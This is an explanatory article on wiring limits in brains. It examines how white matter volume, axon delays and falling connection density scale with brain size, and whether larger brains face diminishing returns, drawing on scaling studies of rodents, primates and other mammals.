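# Do Larger Brains Face Diminishing Returns? Wiring, Delay and Connectivity Limits in Brains and Machines

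## What the claim says and the parts of a brain it concerns

A group of models in theoretical neuroscience predicts that doubling the number of neurons in a brain, while keeping its design the same, would less than double what it can do. Neurons are nerve cells, which receive signals from other neurons and send out brief electrical pulses, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion of them. In these models, wiring limits the gains because the fibers that connect neurons take up space, signals need time to travel along them, and each neuron in a larger brain reaches a smaller fraction of the others. Some of the models also predict a size beyond which further growth brings no benefit, usually two to three times that of the present human brain.

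The condition that the brain keeps its design means that the larger brain has the same kinds of cells as existing brains and continues the trends anatomists find when they compare small brains with large ones. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, states that the extrapolations assume brains will go on developing as they did in the past, and that new structures or more specialized areas could invalidate them. These models therefore describe an enlarged version of the brain we have, not the best machine that someone could build out of neurons.

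### Diminishing returns, an optimum and a maximum

Discussions of brain size often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The graph below helps to distinguish them by plotting what a brain can do against its size, with the present human brain at 1 on both axes. The curves are invented for illustration, not fitted to data.

*Diminishing returns* means that each added neuron still helps, but less than the one before. If ability grew as the square root of brain size, for example, a brain twice the present size would have about 1.41 times the ability, and doubling ability would take a brain four times the present size.

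An *optimum* is a best size, so the curve rises to a peak and then falls. Added tissue helps until the brain reaches that size, after which it slows or crowds the rest of the brain by more than it contributes. The formula x(4 − x)/3, where x is size as a multiple of the present size, gives a curve of this kind. The score peaks at 1.33 when the brain is twice its present size and falls back to today's score of 1 at three times. A brain that large could exist, but it would be no better than ours.

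A *maximum* is a size that no brain of the given design can exceed, for instance because a larger one would have no room for some necessary part. The curve ends there, but it could have any shape up to that point, including a straight line that climbs steeply.

If performance rises smoothly with brain size to a peak and then falls, the gains must shrink before the peak, so an optimum size implies diminishing returns. But even proof that each added neuron helps less than the last would not establish whether performance ever falls, because the gains could keep shrinking without becoming losses. To infer a best size from measured trends in wiring and speed, a modeler must also assume how much extra wiring and delay each reduce performance, and that assumption is usually much harder to check than the trends.

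There is also a weaker kind of optimum, set by the food a brain needs. If every neuron needs the same amount of food and each helps less than the last, then at some size the next neuron isn't worth feeding, even on the square-root curve. Unlike the size at which performance peaks, this optimum changes when food gets easier to find.

The published wording can make it hard to tell which claim is meant. Hofman writes that the brain seems to reach "its maximum processing capacity" at about 3,500 cubic centimeters. "Maximum" here means the peak of processing capacity as brain size increases, so the claim is about an optimum. The same model has a separate ceiling on size at about 8,750 cubic centimeters. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, by the science writer Douglas Fox, opens by suggesting that physical law may stop the human brain from becoming ever more powerful. Yet Simon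 Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Fox that he doubts there is a hard limit: "It's more likely you just have a law of diminishing returns." Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, also told Fox that diminishing returns were very likely. Both gave their judgments in interviews, and neither gave a number.

Researchers have also proposed that heat, energy supply and the width of the birth canal limit brain size, but the models discussed here concern wiring and signaling.

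### Neurons, wires and the neocortex

A neuron collects signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own pulses out along an axon, which serves as the brain's wire. An axon can be a fraction of a millimeter long or run from one side of the brain to the other, and it branches at its far end. The tips of the branches form synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. Many axons are also wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes them conduct faster than unmyelinated axons of the same thickness.

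Gray matter contains cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and short local axons that mostly lack myelin. White matter consists of long axons, most of which are myelinated in large brains. Very roughly, gray matter does the computing and white matter carries messages between distant parts of the gray matter. The division matters because the two tissues grow at different rates as brains get larger.

Most of the size models describe the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which anatomists usually divide into six layers. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, gives its thickness as 0.4 to 2.8 millimeters across species. Large brains have a much wider sheet but not a much thicker one, and the sheet has to fold to fit inside the skull. Hofman puts the surface of the human cortex at about 2,000 square centimeters,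 the area of a square 45 centimeters on a side, in a brain of about 1,400 cubic centimeters.

The neocortex makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex, so a model of it covers most of the brain's volume but only a minority of its neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), reports that the human cerebral cortex, including the white matter beneath it, takes up as much as 82% of the brain. Yet in most mammals, including humans, the cortex holds only 20 to 25% of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Across species, the cerebellum has about four neurons for each one in the cortex.

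The count of 86 billion neurons replaced an older figure of 100 billion, which still appears, including in Hofman's paper. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that the older figure became established in the literature around 1991 without any clear study behind it. The newer one comes from 2009 work by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who turned brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counted those carrying a marker for neurons. This method avoids the problem that neurons are packed much more densely in some places than in others.

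The usual figure of around 86 billion neurons is a real measurement, but it rests on four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. Goriely calculates that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and counted 62 to 72 billion, which places the average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges for the average meet only at about 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The women's brains were lighter and older, but within that group the count did not follow brain weight, and sex alone is not known to make a difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure against this criticism but recommended that scientists use it with caution.

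The dispute over neuron counts does not affect Hofman's size estimates, because they come from tissue volumes. A mistaken count would matter more for a model that uses the number of neurons to calculate how many connections they need.

Counts for the cortex alone vary even more. The usual figure is about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the brain's total, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, another 2024 review. It also lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others.

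Cortical neurons seem to have several thousand synapses on average, and large ones tens of thousands. *Variation and convergence* reports an average of about 4,850 in the human inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe. Researchers get this number by dividing the density of synapses by the density of neurons, which averages large and small cells together. For a single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the neocortex, the same review gives an estimate of about 20,000. This estimate is made by counting spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form, along short stretches and scaling up to the whole cell. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* (2022) gives a figure as high as 30,000 for one pyramidal neuron and a total of about 100 trillion spines for the human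 cortex. Divided among 16 billion neurons, that total is about 6,000 each.

Axon speed varies far more. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) measured it in 74 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain in preparation for surgery. They gave a brief electrical pulse at one place and timed the peak response of the receiving neurons at another. In adults, signals traveled at about 3 to 6 meters per second on long fibers between regions and about 2 to 3 meters per second on short fibers between neighboring folds. These figures include some time spent at the synapse, so the axons themselves are probably a bit faster.

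These speeds are typical, but some signals travel much more slowly or quickly. *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* collects estimates of just 0.1 to 0.5 meters per second for signals that spread sideways through the gray matter of a cat's visual cortex. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites speeds of up to 27 meters per second in monkeys. The same study found a few human axons 9 micrometers thick, which might be fast enough to carry a signal 15 centimeters in 5 milliseconds. At 5 meters per second, the same trip takes 30 milliseconds. Any argument that a larger brain would be too slow therefore depends on whether typical axons or the rare fast ones determine its speed.

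### Scaling exponents

The models describe growth with power laws of the form y = a·x^b, where x and y are quantities such as the number of neurons and brain mass, a is a constant, and b is the scaling exponent. If b is 1, y grows in proportion to x. It grows faster than proportionally if b is above 1 and more slowly if b is below 1.

In Herculano-Houzel's comparison of rodents and primates, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.5 among rodents and about 1.0 among primates. Ten times the neurons therefore means a brain about 32 times as heavy in rodents (she gives 35, which fits an exponent slightly above 1.5), but only 10 or 11 times as heavy in primates. By the rodent rule, a brain of human weight would hold about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number.

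The same law also gives the number of neurons an animal gains from extra brain tissue. Doubling the mass of a rodent brain multiplies its neurons by 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, and the Scientific American article gives the same 60% gain. Even if every neuron were equally useful, a rodent would therefore see diminishing returns to brain volume, while a primate would see little or none. Any claim about returns to size needs a definition of size, either neuron count or volume, because a result for one may not hold for the other. *Of mice and men* (2025), for example, reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimeter in human temporal cortex, against 137,600 in the mouse.

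The exponents also describe only existing brains, and the human brain is the largest among living primates. Any claim about a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimeters therefore extends the fitted line beyond its last data point. The line may well continue, but no living primate has a brain large enough to confirm it, and the further the line is extended, the more a small error in b distorts the prediction.

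### What counts as doing more

The vertical axis of the graph is harder to define than the horizontal one. "Doing more" could mean remembering more, responding faster or handling a wider range of tasks, and these don't necessarily rise and fall together.

*Variation and convergence* describes a comparison of 25 primate species in which the density of synapses in two areas of the cortex differed by less than a factor of two, while brain weight differed by a factor of about 500. If that holds generally, the number of synapses grows almost in proportion to gray matter. If memory depends on the number of synapses, a larger brain could then keep storing more, with no apparent best size. For speed of response, however, a small brain is best unless axons get faster to compensate, because signals have farther to travel in a larger brain.

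Range of tasks is the vaguest of these measures, though it is perhaps closest to what people mean by intelligence. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggests that a larger brain might work with many more concepts than the perhaps 30,000 that human languages have common words for. It might also hold more than the five to seven items that adults can keep in working memory, the store for things in current use, and control more moving parts at once. People learned to fly helicopters, for example, but quadcopters needed digital controllers. Wolfram offers these ideas as conjectures, based partly on an analogy with artificial neural networks, and does not calculate how any of these abilities would change with brain volume.

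Modelers who do calculate a limit need a more definite measure, and each picks their own. Hofman uses "processing capacity" and infers its peak from the volume that a growing neocortex leaves for the rest of the brain. An earlier model by Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), which Hofman describes, estimates how much information a brain can process per unit of time, given how densely its neurons connect and how fast its axons conduct. No one has measured either quantity in an animal's behavior. Two models can therefore give similar brain sizes even if they differ on what a brain of that size would be best at.

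## How wiring takes up a growing share of a larger brain

Each wire takes up space and pushes neurons farther apart, so other wires have to be longer. Because of this feedback, a brain's volume can grow faster than its number of neurons. In *Brain Size and Number of Neurons*, the neuroanatomist Braitenberg (2001) calculated how much faster for several simplified brains.

### Deriving the volume from the wires

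Suppose that wires fill the whole brain and that each one is as long as the brain is wide. A brain of volume V is about V^(1/3) wide, and a wire of thickness d has a cross-section of about d², so:

V ≈ (number of wires) × d² × V^(1/3)

Dividing both sides by V^(1/3) and raising the result to the power 3/2 gives:

V ≈ (number of wires)^(3/2) × d³

The number of wires depends on how the neurons connect. If each of N neurons links directly to a fixed fraction of the others, say one in a thousand, then doubling N doubles both the number of neurons and the links each one has, so the number of wires grows as N². The volume grows as N³. If each neuron instead keeps a fixed number of links, the number of wires grows as N and the volume as N^(3/2).

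| Neurons | Volume, fixed fraction of links | Volume, fixed number of links | Volume per neuron, fixed number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 64 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Under the fixed-fraction rule, a brain soon becomes absurdly large as neurons are added. Braitenberg calculated that connecting each of 10 billion neurons to every other one, with fibers one square micrometer in cross-section, would take 350 cubic kilometers. Connecting a mouse's 10 million neurons this way would still take 350 cubic meters. But a thousand neurons would fit into about a third of a cubic millimeter, so full connection is possible in a very small cluster.

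Giving each neuron a realistic number of contacts doesn't solve the problem if every contact has its own long wire. With 10,000 such wires for each of 10 billion neurons, the same formula gives a volume of about 350 cubic meters. Real neurons avoid this because one axon serves thousands of synapses, most of them close together.

If each neuron has one brain-wide fiber, the fixed-number rule gives much more sensible volumes of 1,000 cubic centimeters for 10 billion neurons and 1 cubic centimeter for the 100 million that Braitenberg assigned to a rat. These volumes match real brains partly by luck, because the fiber thickness was a convenient guess. For the newer count of 86 billion human neurons, the rule would give about 25,000 cubic centimeters, some 18 times the real volume. But most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where fibers are short. For the 16 billion or so in the cortex,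 the rule gives about 2,000 cubic centimeters, compared with a real volume of about 1,150 for the cortex and its white matter.

Even under the rule that needs less wiring, adding volume gives diminishing returns, because volume per neuron grows as the square root of the number of neurons, N. Doubling N doubles the number of wires and makes each one 1.4 times as long. Doubling the volume therefore adds only 60% more neurons, as in rodent brains. At any size, the next neuron adds 1.5 times the average volume per neuron, because it also lengthens the other neurons' wires. Under the fixed-fraction rule, doubling the volume adds only 26% more neurons.

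The derivation makes three assumptions that may not hold in real brains. The first is that wires fill the brain, which is roughly true of gray matter. By Braitenberg's figures, axons, dendrites and their spines make up 72% of the mouse cortex. The second is that wires keep the same thickness. Doubling the thickness of every wire multiplies the brain's volume by eight, because each wire has four times the cross-section and must cross a brain twice as wide. The third is that wires lengthen in proportion to the brain's width, which need not be true if most of them are local.

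### Testing the rule against neuron counts

Braitenberg found that four of the five mammals he plotted followed the 3/2 power, while humans had more neurons than it predicted. He had to estimate neuron totals from older measurements of density and volume. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) used counts from the newer method of suspending cell nuclei in liquid. They compared five rodents, from mouse to capybara, with a group of nonhuman primates.

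The cortex and its white matter showed the same contrast between rodents and primates as the whole brain. Their combined volume grew as the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents, slightly steeper than the fixed-number rule, and 0.97 in primates. The difference was larger for white matter alone, where the exponent was 2.0 in rodents and 1.08 in primates.

Fiber thickness probably explains part of the gap. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues used the number of non-neuronal cells in white matter as a stand-in for the total length of its myelinated fibers, since many of these cells make the myelin. White matter volume grew faster than the number of these cells in rodents but not in primates, which suggests that the average fiber gets thicker only in rodents. Primates also seem to save space because a smaller fraction of their neurons send axons into the white matter as the cortex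 grows.

The primate exponent is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.16. Two macaque species in the sample had almost the same volume of gray matter, but one was counted as having twice as many neurons as the other. Even so, the whole interval lies well below 1.5. If the rule applied unchanged to primates, the added wiring would make volume per neuron rise steeply, but these data show little or no rise. Larger primate brains may lose connections instead.

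### White matter compared with gray matter

Most studies compare the volume of white matter with that of other tissue, because volumes are easier to obtain than neuron counts. In Hofman's data on anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans), white matter grows as brain volume to the power 1.24. Gray matter grows almost in proportion to the brain, with an exponent of 0.985, so white matter would grow as gray matter volume to the power of about 1.26.

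Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, found a lower exponent of 1.10 for white matter against gray. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) on 14 primate species, from a galago with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimeters to humans. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 1.21, so on these data alone the two tissues could be growing in proportion. Other primate studies make that less likely. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, for example, reports 1.18 for 18 anthropoid species, with a confidence interval entirely above 1.

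The best-known figure for mammals in general comes from Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski (2000). In *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex*, they fitted data from 59 species, from shrews to elephants, and found that white matter grows as gray matter to the power 1.23. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, found an exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex of 45 mammals.

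| Study | Animals | White matter measured against | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman | Anthropoid primates | Whole brain | 1.24 |
| Ardesch and colleagues | 14 primates | Cortical gray matter | 1.10 |
| *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* | 18 anthropoid primates | Neocortical gray matter | 1.18 |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | Primates without humans | Cortical gray matter | 1.18 |
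| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | 5 rodents | Cortical gray matter | 1.25 |
| Zhang and Sejnowski | 59 mammals | Cortical gray matter | 1.23 |
| Bush and Allman | 45 mammals | Neocortical gray matter | 1.28 |

Doubling the gray matter multiplies the white matter by 2.14 if the exponent is 1.10, and by 2.43 if it is 1.28. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, attributes the spread in earlier values, from 1.22 to 1.33, to differences in the species studied. In the table, rodents and primates have similar exponents, although rodents need far more extra white matter for each added neuron. The exponents don't reflect this difference because gray matter per neuron also grows in rodents.

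Zhang and Sejnowski explained their law with an argument similar to the fixed-number rule. They assumed that every square millimeter of cortex sends out long fibers with the same total cross-sectional area. They also assumed that the brain packs these fibers so compactly that their average length grows only in proportion to the width of the gray matter, or G^(1/3), where G is gray matter volume. White matter volume is then proportional to cortical surface area times G^(1/3). Surface area is G divided by cortical thickness, so if thickness stayed constant, white matter would grow as G^(4/3). But the cortex thickens slightly in larger brains, roughly as G^0.10, which lowers the exponent from 4/3 to about 1.23, the measured value.

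The agreement is striking, but later data undercut the assumption that one patch of cortex is much like another. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues found about 46,000 neurons under each square millimeter of cortex in the mouse and 25,500 in the capybara. Among primates, the number varied threefold, with no consistent trend by size. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* reports that no single law relates white matter to gray matter across mammals, and that mammalian brains do not minimize wiring. The clearest exception is hoofed mammals such as giraffes and deer, whose white matter, as Ardesch and colleagues note, does not show the disproportionate growth found in primates. A mammal can therefore have a larger brain without giving a larger share of its cortex to long-distance wiring, though the volumes alone don't show what it gives up in connections or speed.

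### White matter's share of the brain

Hofman reports that white matter makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny South American monkey, and about 35% in humans. Ardesch and colleagues give a much narrower range, from 37% in the galago to 48% in humans.

The human figures differ partly because they are shares of different things. Hofman's 35% is a share of the whole brain, including the cerebellum and brainstem, while the 48% is a share of the cerebrum, which excludes them. Hofman also puts white matter at over 40% of the human neocortex. This is consistent with his 35%, because if the cortex and its white matter take up 82% of the brain, 35% of the brain is about 43% of the cortex and its white matter. Ardesch and colleagues also quote 40 to 41% for chimpanzees and humans, from Zhang and Sejnowski, as a share of the total brain. It is more likely a share of the cortex, because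 that is the tissue Zhang and Sejnowski studied.

Measuring white matter as a share of the cortex rather than the whole brain can't explain the disagreement about small primates. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues' measurements put white matter at 30% of the cortex in the common marmoset, a close relative of the pygmy marmoset. For that to equal 9% of the brain, the cortex would have to make up less than a third of the brain, but Hofman gives 40% even for mice. The methods probably differ in where they place the boundary between grey and white matter, which is harder to see in a very small brain. This difference also affects the exponents, because a higher white matter share in the smallest brains makes the fitted line flatter.

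Hofman extends his line to a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimeters and gets 1,470 cubic centimeters of white matter, or about half the brain. But the line overestimates the share in a human-sized brain, giving about 41% when the actual figure is 35%. If white matter grew at Hofman's exponent from the actual human figure, its share would rise from 35% to only about 42% at 3,000 cubic centimeters.

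A deeper problem with extending such lines is that the sum of two different power laws is not itself a power law, as de Lussanet (2015) points out in *How the flow and processing of information shapes the cerebrum*. Gray matter, white matter and their total therefore can't all follow straight lines on a logarithmic graph, even if each looks straight over the range of living animals. In Hofman's figures, gray matter is about half of the human brain, and its share hardly changes with brain size. If white matter also took up half, almost nothing would remain for the cerebellum and everything else, so at least one of the trends would have to bend before then.

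### Saving wire with folds and local links

Hofman calculates that a mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have only about 480 square centimeters of cortex, while the folded human brain has 2,000. A smooth sphere with that much surface would be 25 centimeters across and enclose about 8,400 cubic centimeters, six times the volume of a human brain. Fibers crossing it would be about 1.8 times as long as fibers crossing a sphere with the human brain's volume. Folding avoids most of that extra length by bringing distant parts of the cortex closer together, and the shorter fibers also take up less space.

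One hypothesis, which Hofman traces to David Van Essen, is that tension in the axons folds the cortex. As the brain develops, the axons would pull strongly connected regions toward each other, shortening the wiring without a separate plan for it. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio* also connects folding with compact white matter, but describes the compactness as a by-product of the physical process that folds the cortex. On that account, folding can shorten the wiring without minimizing it.

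Folding also has a drawback, because long fibers from the cortex in a fold have to leave through its base, and packing in more folds makes each one narrower. Beyond some point, extra folding would add cortex while narrowing the opening that connects it to the rest of the brain.

Keeping most links local reduces wiring more, because wires then need not lengthen with the brain. If each neuron has the same total length of fiber in every species, volume grows only in proportion to N. The cerebellum comes close to this. Its most numerous cells, the granule cells, send out fibers that run a few millimeters in each direction whether the animal is large or small, and Braitenberg found that the density of these cells changes little across five mammals. The rule doesn't hold for the larger Purkinje cells, which become less dense as the cerebellum grows. Bush and Allman's exponent for white against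 gray matter is also lower in the cerebellum, at 1.13, than in the neocortex.

Purely local wiring would leave distant parts of the cortex without direct links, so Braitenberg also considered a mixture of local and long fibers. He divided N neurons into √N compartments of √N neurons each, with local fibers inside each compartment. Each neuron in a compartment sends one long fiber to a different compartment, so every compartment connects directly to every other. For 10 billion neurons, there would be 100,000 compartments of 100,000 neurons each. With only one long fiber per neuron, the volume of long fibers grows as N^(3/2) instead of N³. Braitenberg estimated that a compartment would be about 1 millimeter across in humans and 0.17 millimeters in mice, and the predicted volume of white matter roughly matches that of humans, monkeys and mice. Most neurons in different compartments have no direct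 link, but signals can still travel between them through a few relays.

Real primate brains seem to economize even further. In Ardesch and colleagues' figures, cortical surface increases about 140-fold from the galago to humans, and the width of the cerebrum increases about 7-fold. If every square centimeter of cortex kept the same number of long fibers, at the same thickness and spanning the same fraction of the brain, white matter would have to increase almost 1,000-fold, but it increases only about 450-fold. Each square centimeter of human cortex must therefore have fewer long fibers than the same area of galago cortex, thinner ones, or ones that span a smaller fraction of the brain.

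## Falling connection density as neurons are added

If larger primate brains have fewer long fibers per square centimeter of cortex, they also have fewer direct routes between distant neurons. Connection density is the fraction of possible direct connections that exist. If each of N neurons connects directly to k others, the density is k/(N − 1), because each neuron has N − 1 possible partners. With 10 billion neurons and 10,000 partners each, the density is one in a million. If the network grows to 100 billion neurons and k stays the same, the density drops to one in ten million.

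This tenfold drop matters only if signals cannot easily take indirect routes.

### Steps between neurons

Suppose that each neuron's partners are a random sample of the whole network. A signal can then reach k neurons in one step, about k² in two and about k³ in three. It reaches all N neurons after L steps, where k^L = N, so the typical path length is:

L ≈ log N / log k

With k = 10,000, this gives 10/4 = 2.5 steps for 10 billion neurons and 11/4 = 2.75 steps for 100 billion, so a tenfold increase in neurons adds only a quarter of a step.

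Real paths have a whole number of steps, which makes the difference even smaller. Two steps reach at most 100 million neurons, or 1% of the smaller network and 0.1% of the larger one. Three steps give a trillion routes, enough to reach almost every neuron in either network, so nearly all pairs are three steps apart. But there are about 100 of these routes from one neuron to any other in the smaller network, and only about 10 in the larger one. Having fewer routes may matter more than path length, because a cortical neuron usually needs many inputs at nearly the same time to fire.

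The formula also assumes that neurons connect at random, which would make most connections long and the wiring too bulky to fit in a head. Braitenberg calculated that a network of 10 billion neurons, each with 10,000 long wires, would occupy 350 cubic meters. Real cortical neurons get most of their inputs from nearby, but if all connections were local, paths between distant neurons would be very long.

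A few long links can greatly shorten the paths between nodes in a network. In a standard example from Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz (1998), 1,000 nodes form a ring and each links to its 10 nearest neighbors, which makes the average path about 50 steps. Redirecting 50 of the 5,000 links (1%) to random nodes cuts the average to about 10 steps, while a node's neighbors remain almost as tightly linked to one another as before. A random network with the same number of links has an average path of about 3 steps but hardly any local clustering. Networks that combine strong clustering with short paths are called small-world networks. Sparse wiring can therefore add few extra steps, as long as enough long links remain.

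### Whether density has to fall

Terrence Deacon (1990), in *Rethinking Mammalian Brain Evolution*, and James Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal Interconnection as a Function of Brain Size*, argued that larger brains must become less completely connected. If each neuron kept connecting to the same fraction of the others as neurons were added, the wiring would soon make the brain absurdly large. A larger brain therefore has to give up some direct connections, which makes its parts work more independently and, on this view, partly explains why they specialize.

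The argument rules out constant density in a large brain, but k could still rise more slowly than N. Charles Stevens (1989), in *How Cortical Interconnectedness Varies with Network Size*, estimated that a cortical neuron receives direct input from fewer than 3% of the neurons beneath the surrounding square millimeter of cortex. He found that this share hardly changes across brains weighing from about 4 to 400 grams. His result is compatible with Deacon's and Ringo's because he measured connections within a patch of fixed size. A larger brain has more such patches, so a neuron with the same number of local partners connects to a smaller share of the whole cortex.

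Karbowski derived a formula in 2003 for the average connectivity between cortical areas, rather than between individual neurons. Using anatomical data, he found that this connectivity depends only weakly on brain size or not at all. This is compatible with falling density among neurons, because two areas with millions of neurons each can be directly linked even if only a small fraction of those neurons take part.

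Connection density also depends on the number of neurons, and larger brains don't always have more of them. *Variation and convergence* gives 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for whales and elephants, fewer than humans have, even though human brains are smaller. If each neuron had the same number of partners in both species, an elephant's cortex would be more densely connected than a human's.

### Counting synapses per neuron

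How fast density falls depends on how k, the number of partners per neuron, changes as neurons are added. Nobody can yet count all the partners of typical neurons across many species, so researchers count synapses instead. A neuron has more synapses than partners, because one axon often makes several contacts with the same cell, but the two numbers should roughly rise and fall together.

In *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*, Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020) compared 25 primate species and found that synapse density varied by less than a factor of two. They stained a protein found on the sending side of synapses, counted the stained dots in thin slices of two visual areas, and counted neurons in neighboring slices. Synapse density averaged 256 million per cubic millimeter, with no significant trend by brain size. But larger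 brains had fewer neurons per cubic millimeter, so they had more synapses per neuron.

The extremes were 671 synapses per neuron in a tarsier and 5,081 in humans. That 7.6-fold range overstates the effect of brain size because the two figures come from different areas and layers. Within the same area and layers, the fitted trends imply that a brain ten times as heavy has about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many synapses per neuron. Since the number of neurons in primates grows roughly in proportion to brain mass, connection density would fall six- or sevenfold, instead of the tenfold it would fall if synapses per neuron stayed constant.

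The counts are rough because nearly every species was represented by a single brain, and people can differ from one another about as much as the species did. Electron microscopy of five species also showed no significant trend in synapse density, but five animals are too few to reliably detect a modest trend. The microscopy counts were higher than the staining counts, so the trend across species is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

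Other mammals may add synapses faster. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that average synapse size stays about the same across species. If synapses also fill most of the cortex, neurons can have more of them only by spreading out. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* combines this reasoning with measurements across mammals, in which neuron density falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of brain volume. Connections per neuron then grow as the square root of the number of neurons, as in Braitenberg's mixture of local and long fibers.

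That rule fits primates poorly. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) found in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that neuron density in the cortex, including its white matter, falls as N^(−0.15) in primates and N^(−0.69) in other mammals. The tighter packing in primates leaves less room for extra synapses on each neuron.

The table shows what each rule implies when a network grows from 10 billion to 100 billion neurons, starting with 10,000 partners per neuron and a path length of 2.5 steps. Synapse counts stand in for partner counts, and path lengths are calculated with the formula for random networks.

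| Rule for partners per neuron | Partners after growth | Fall in density | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10,000 | 10-fold | 2.75 steps |
| Primate trend from Sherwood and colleagues | About 15,000 | About 7-fold | 2.63 steps |
| Square root of N | 31,600 | 3.2-fold | 2.44 steps |
| Fixed fraction of N | 100,000 | None | 2.20 steps |

Under the square-root rule, density falls but paths become slightly shorter, so lower density does not imply longer paths. The differences in path length are small under every rule.

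### Comparing mouse and primate neurons

Electron microscopy can show individual synapses on reconstructed cells, but only in tiny pieces of tissue. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (Loomba et al., 2022) reports about 12,000 synaptic inputs per pyramidal neuron in mice and 15,000 in humans. Humans have about 1,000 times as many neurons as mice. If the number of partners per neuron increased only as much as the number of synapses, connection density is roughly 800 times lower in humans.

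Constant synapse density does not seem to extend from primates to mice. According to the figures in *Of mice and men*, human temporal cortex has less than a fifth as many neurons per cubic millimeter as mouse cortex. If synapse density were equal, each human neuron would need more than five times as many synapses as a mouse neuron, but Loomba and colleagues found only a quarter more. The samples came from different areas, and the human tissue came from two patients undergoing brain surgery, but this is a large gap for sampling alone to explain.

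In *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse*, Wildenberg and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 15,748 synapses from macaques and mice in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Neurons in macaques received two to five times fewer synapses than similar neurons in mice. According to a 2020 preprint of the study, the cells had similar body sizes and branching patterns in both species, so smaller neurons don't explain the difference.

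The choice of cortical area probably accounts for some of the difference between mice and macaques. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that neurons in the mouse visual and frontal cortex have more spines than those in the macaque visual cortex, but fewer than those in the macaque dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Spine density varies widely between areas in primates, but researchers have found no such gradient in mice. Comparing only the visual cortex can therefore make primate neurons in general look more sparsely connected than they are.

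*Of mice and men*, a newer study, uses computer reconstructions of cortical layers 2 and 3 to compare how mouse and human neurons group together. The human neurons were much sparser, yet they formed more and larger groups in which every neuron connects with every other. The researchers attribute this to human dendrites, which branch more densely around the cell body. The groups come from a model, so they are weaker evidence than synapses seen under a microscope, but they show how a network can become sparser overall while its local circuits become more tightly connected.

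The counts differ on whether primate neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons, but only by a factor of a few. A human brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so connection density falls steeply from mouse to human whichever count is used.

### Links between regions in primates

Brain scans can test whether the long links survive. Ardesch and colleagues had diffusion MRI scans for 13 of their 14 primate species. Diffusion MRI detects the direction water moves along bundles of fibers, and software uses those directions to trace likely routes through the white matter. The researchers divided each hemisphere into 50 regions of about equal area and treated two regions as linked if at least one traced route joined them.

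Connection density, measured here as the share of region pairs with a detectable direct link, fell from 52% in the galago to 31–37% in the larger brains of great apes, including humans. Every species has the same 50 regions per hemisphere, so merely adding neurons to each region would not lower this measure, which differs from density among neurons. If every pair without a direct link were two steps apart, the average path would lengthen only from 1.48 steps to between 1.63 and 1.69.

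The remaining links also became shorter relative to the brain. Links spanning less than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of links in the galago, 29% in the night monkey, 41% in chimpanzees and 60% in humans. This share rose more from chimpanzees to humans than from galagos to chimpanzees, so the trend may depend heavily on the human data. Brain size explained about a third of the variation in the share of longer links.

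Ardesch and colleagues set density equal across species and compared each brain with 1,000 randomly rewired versions of itself, to separate the arrangement of links from their number. Larger brains still had relatively longer paths and more local clustering. Brain size explained about half of the variation in each measure.

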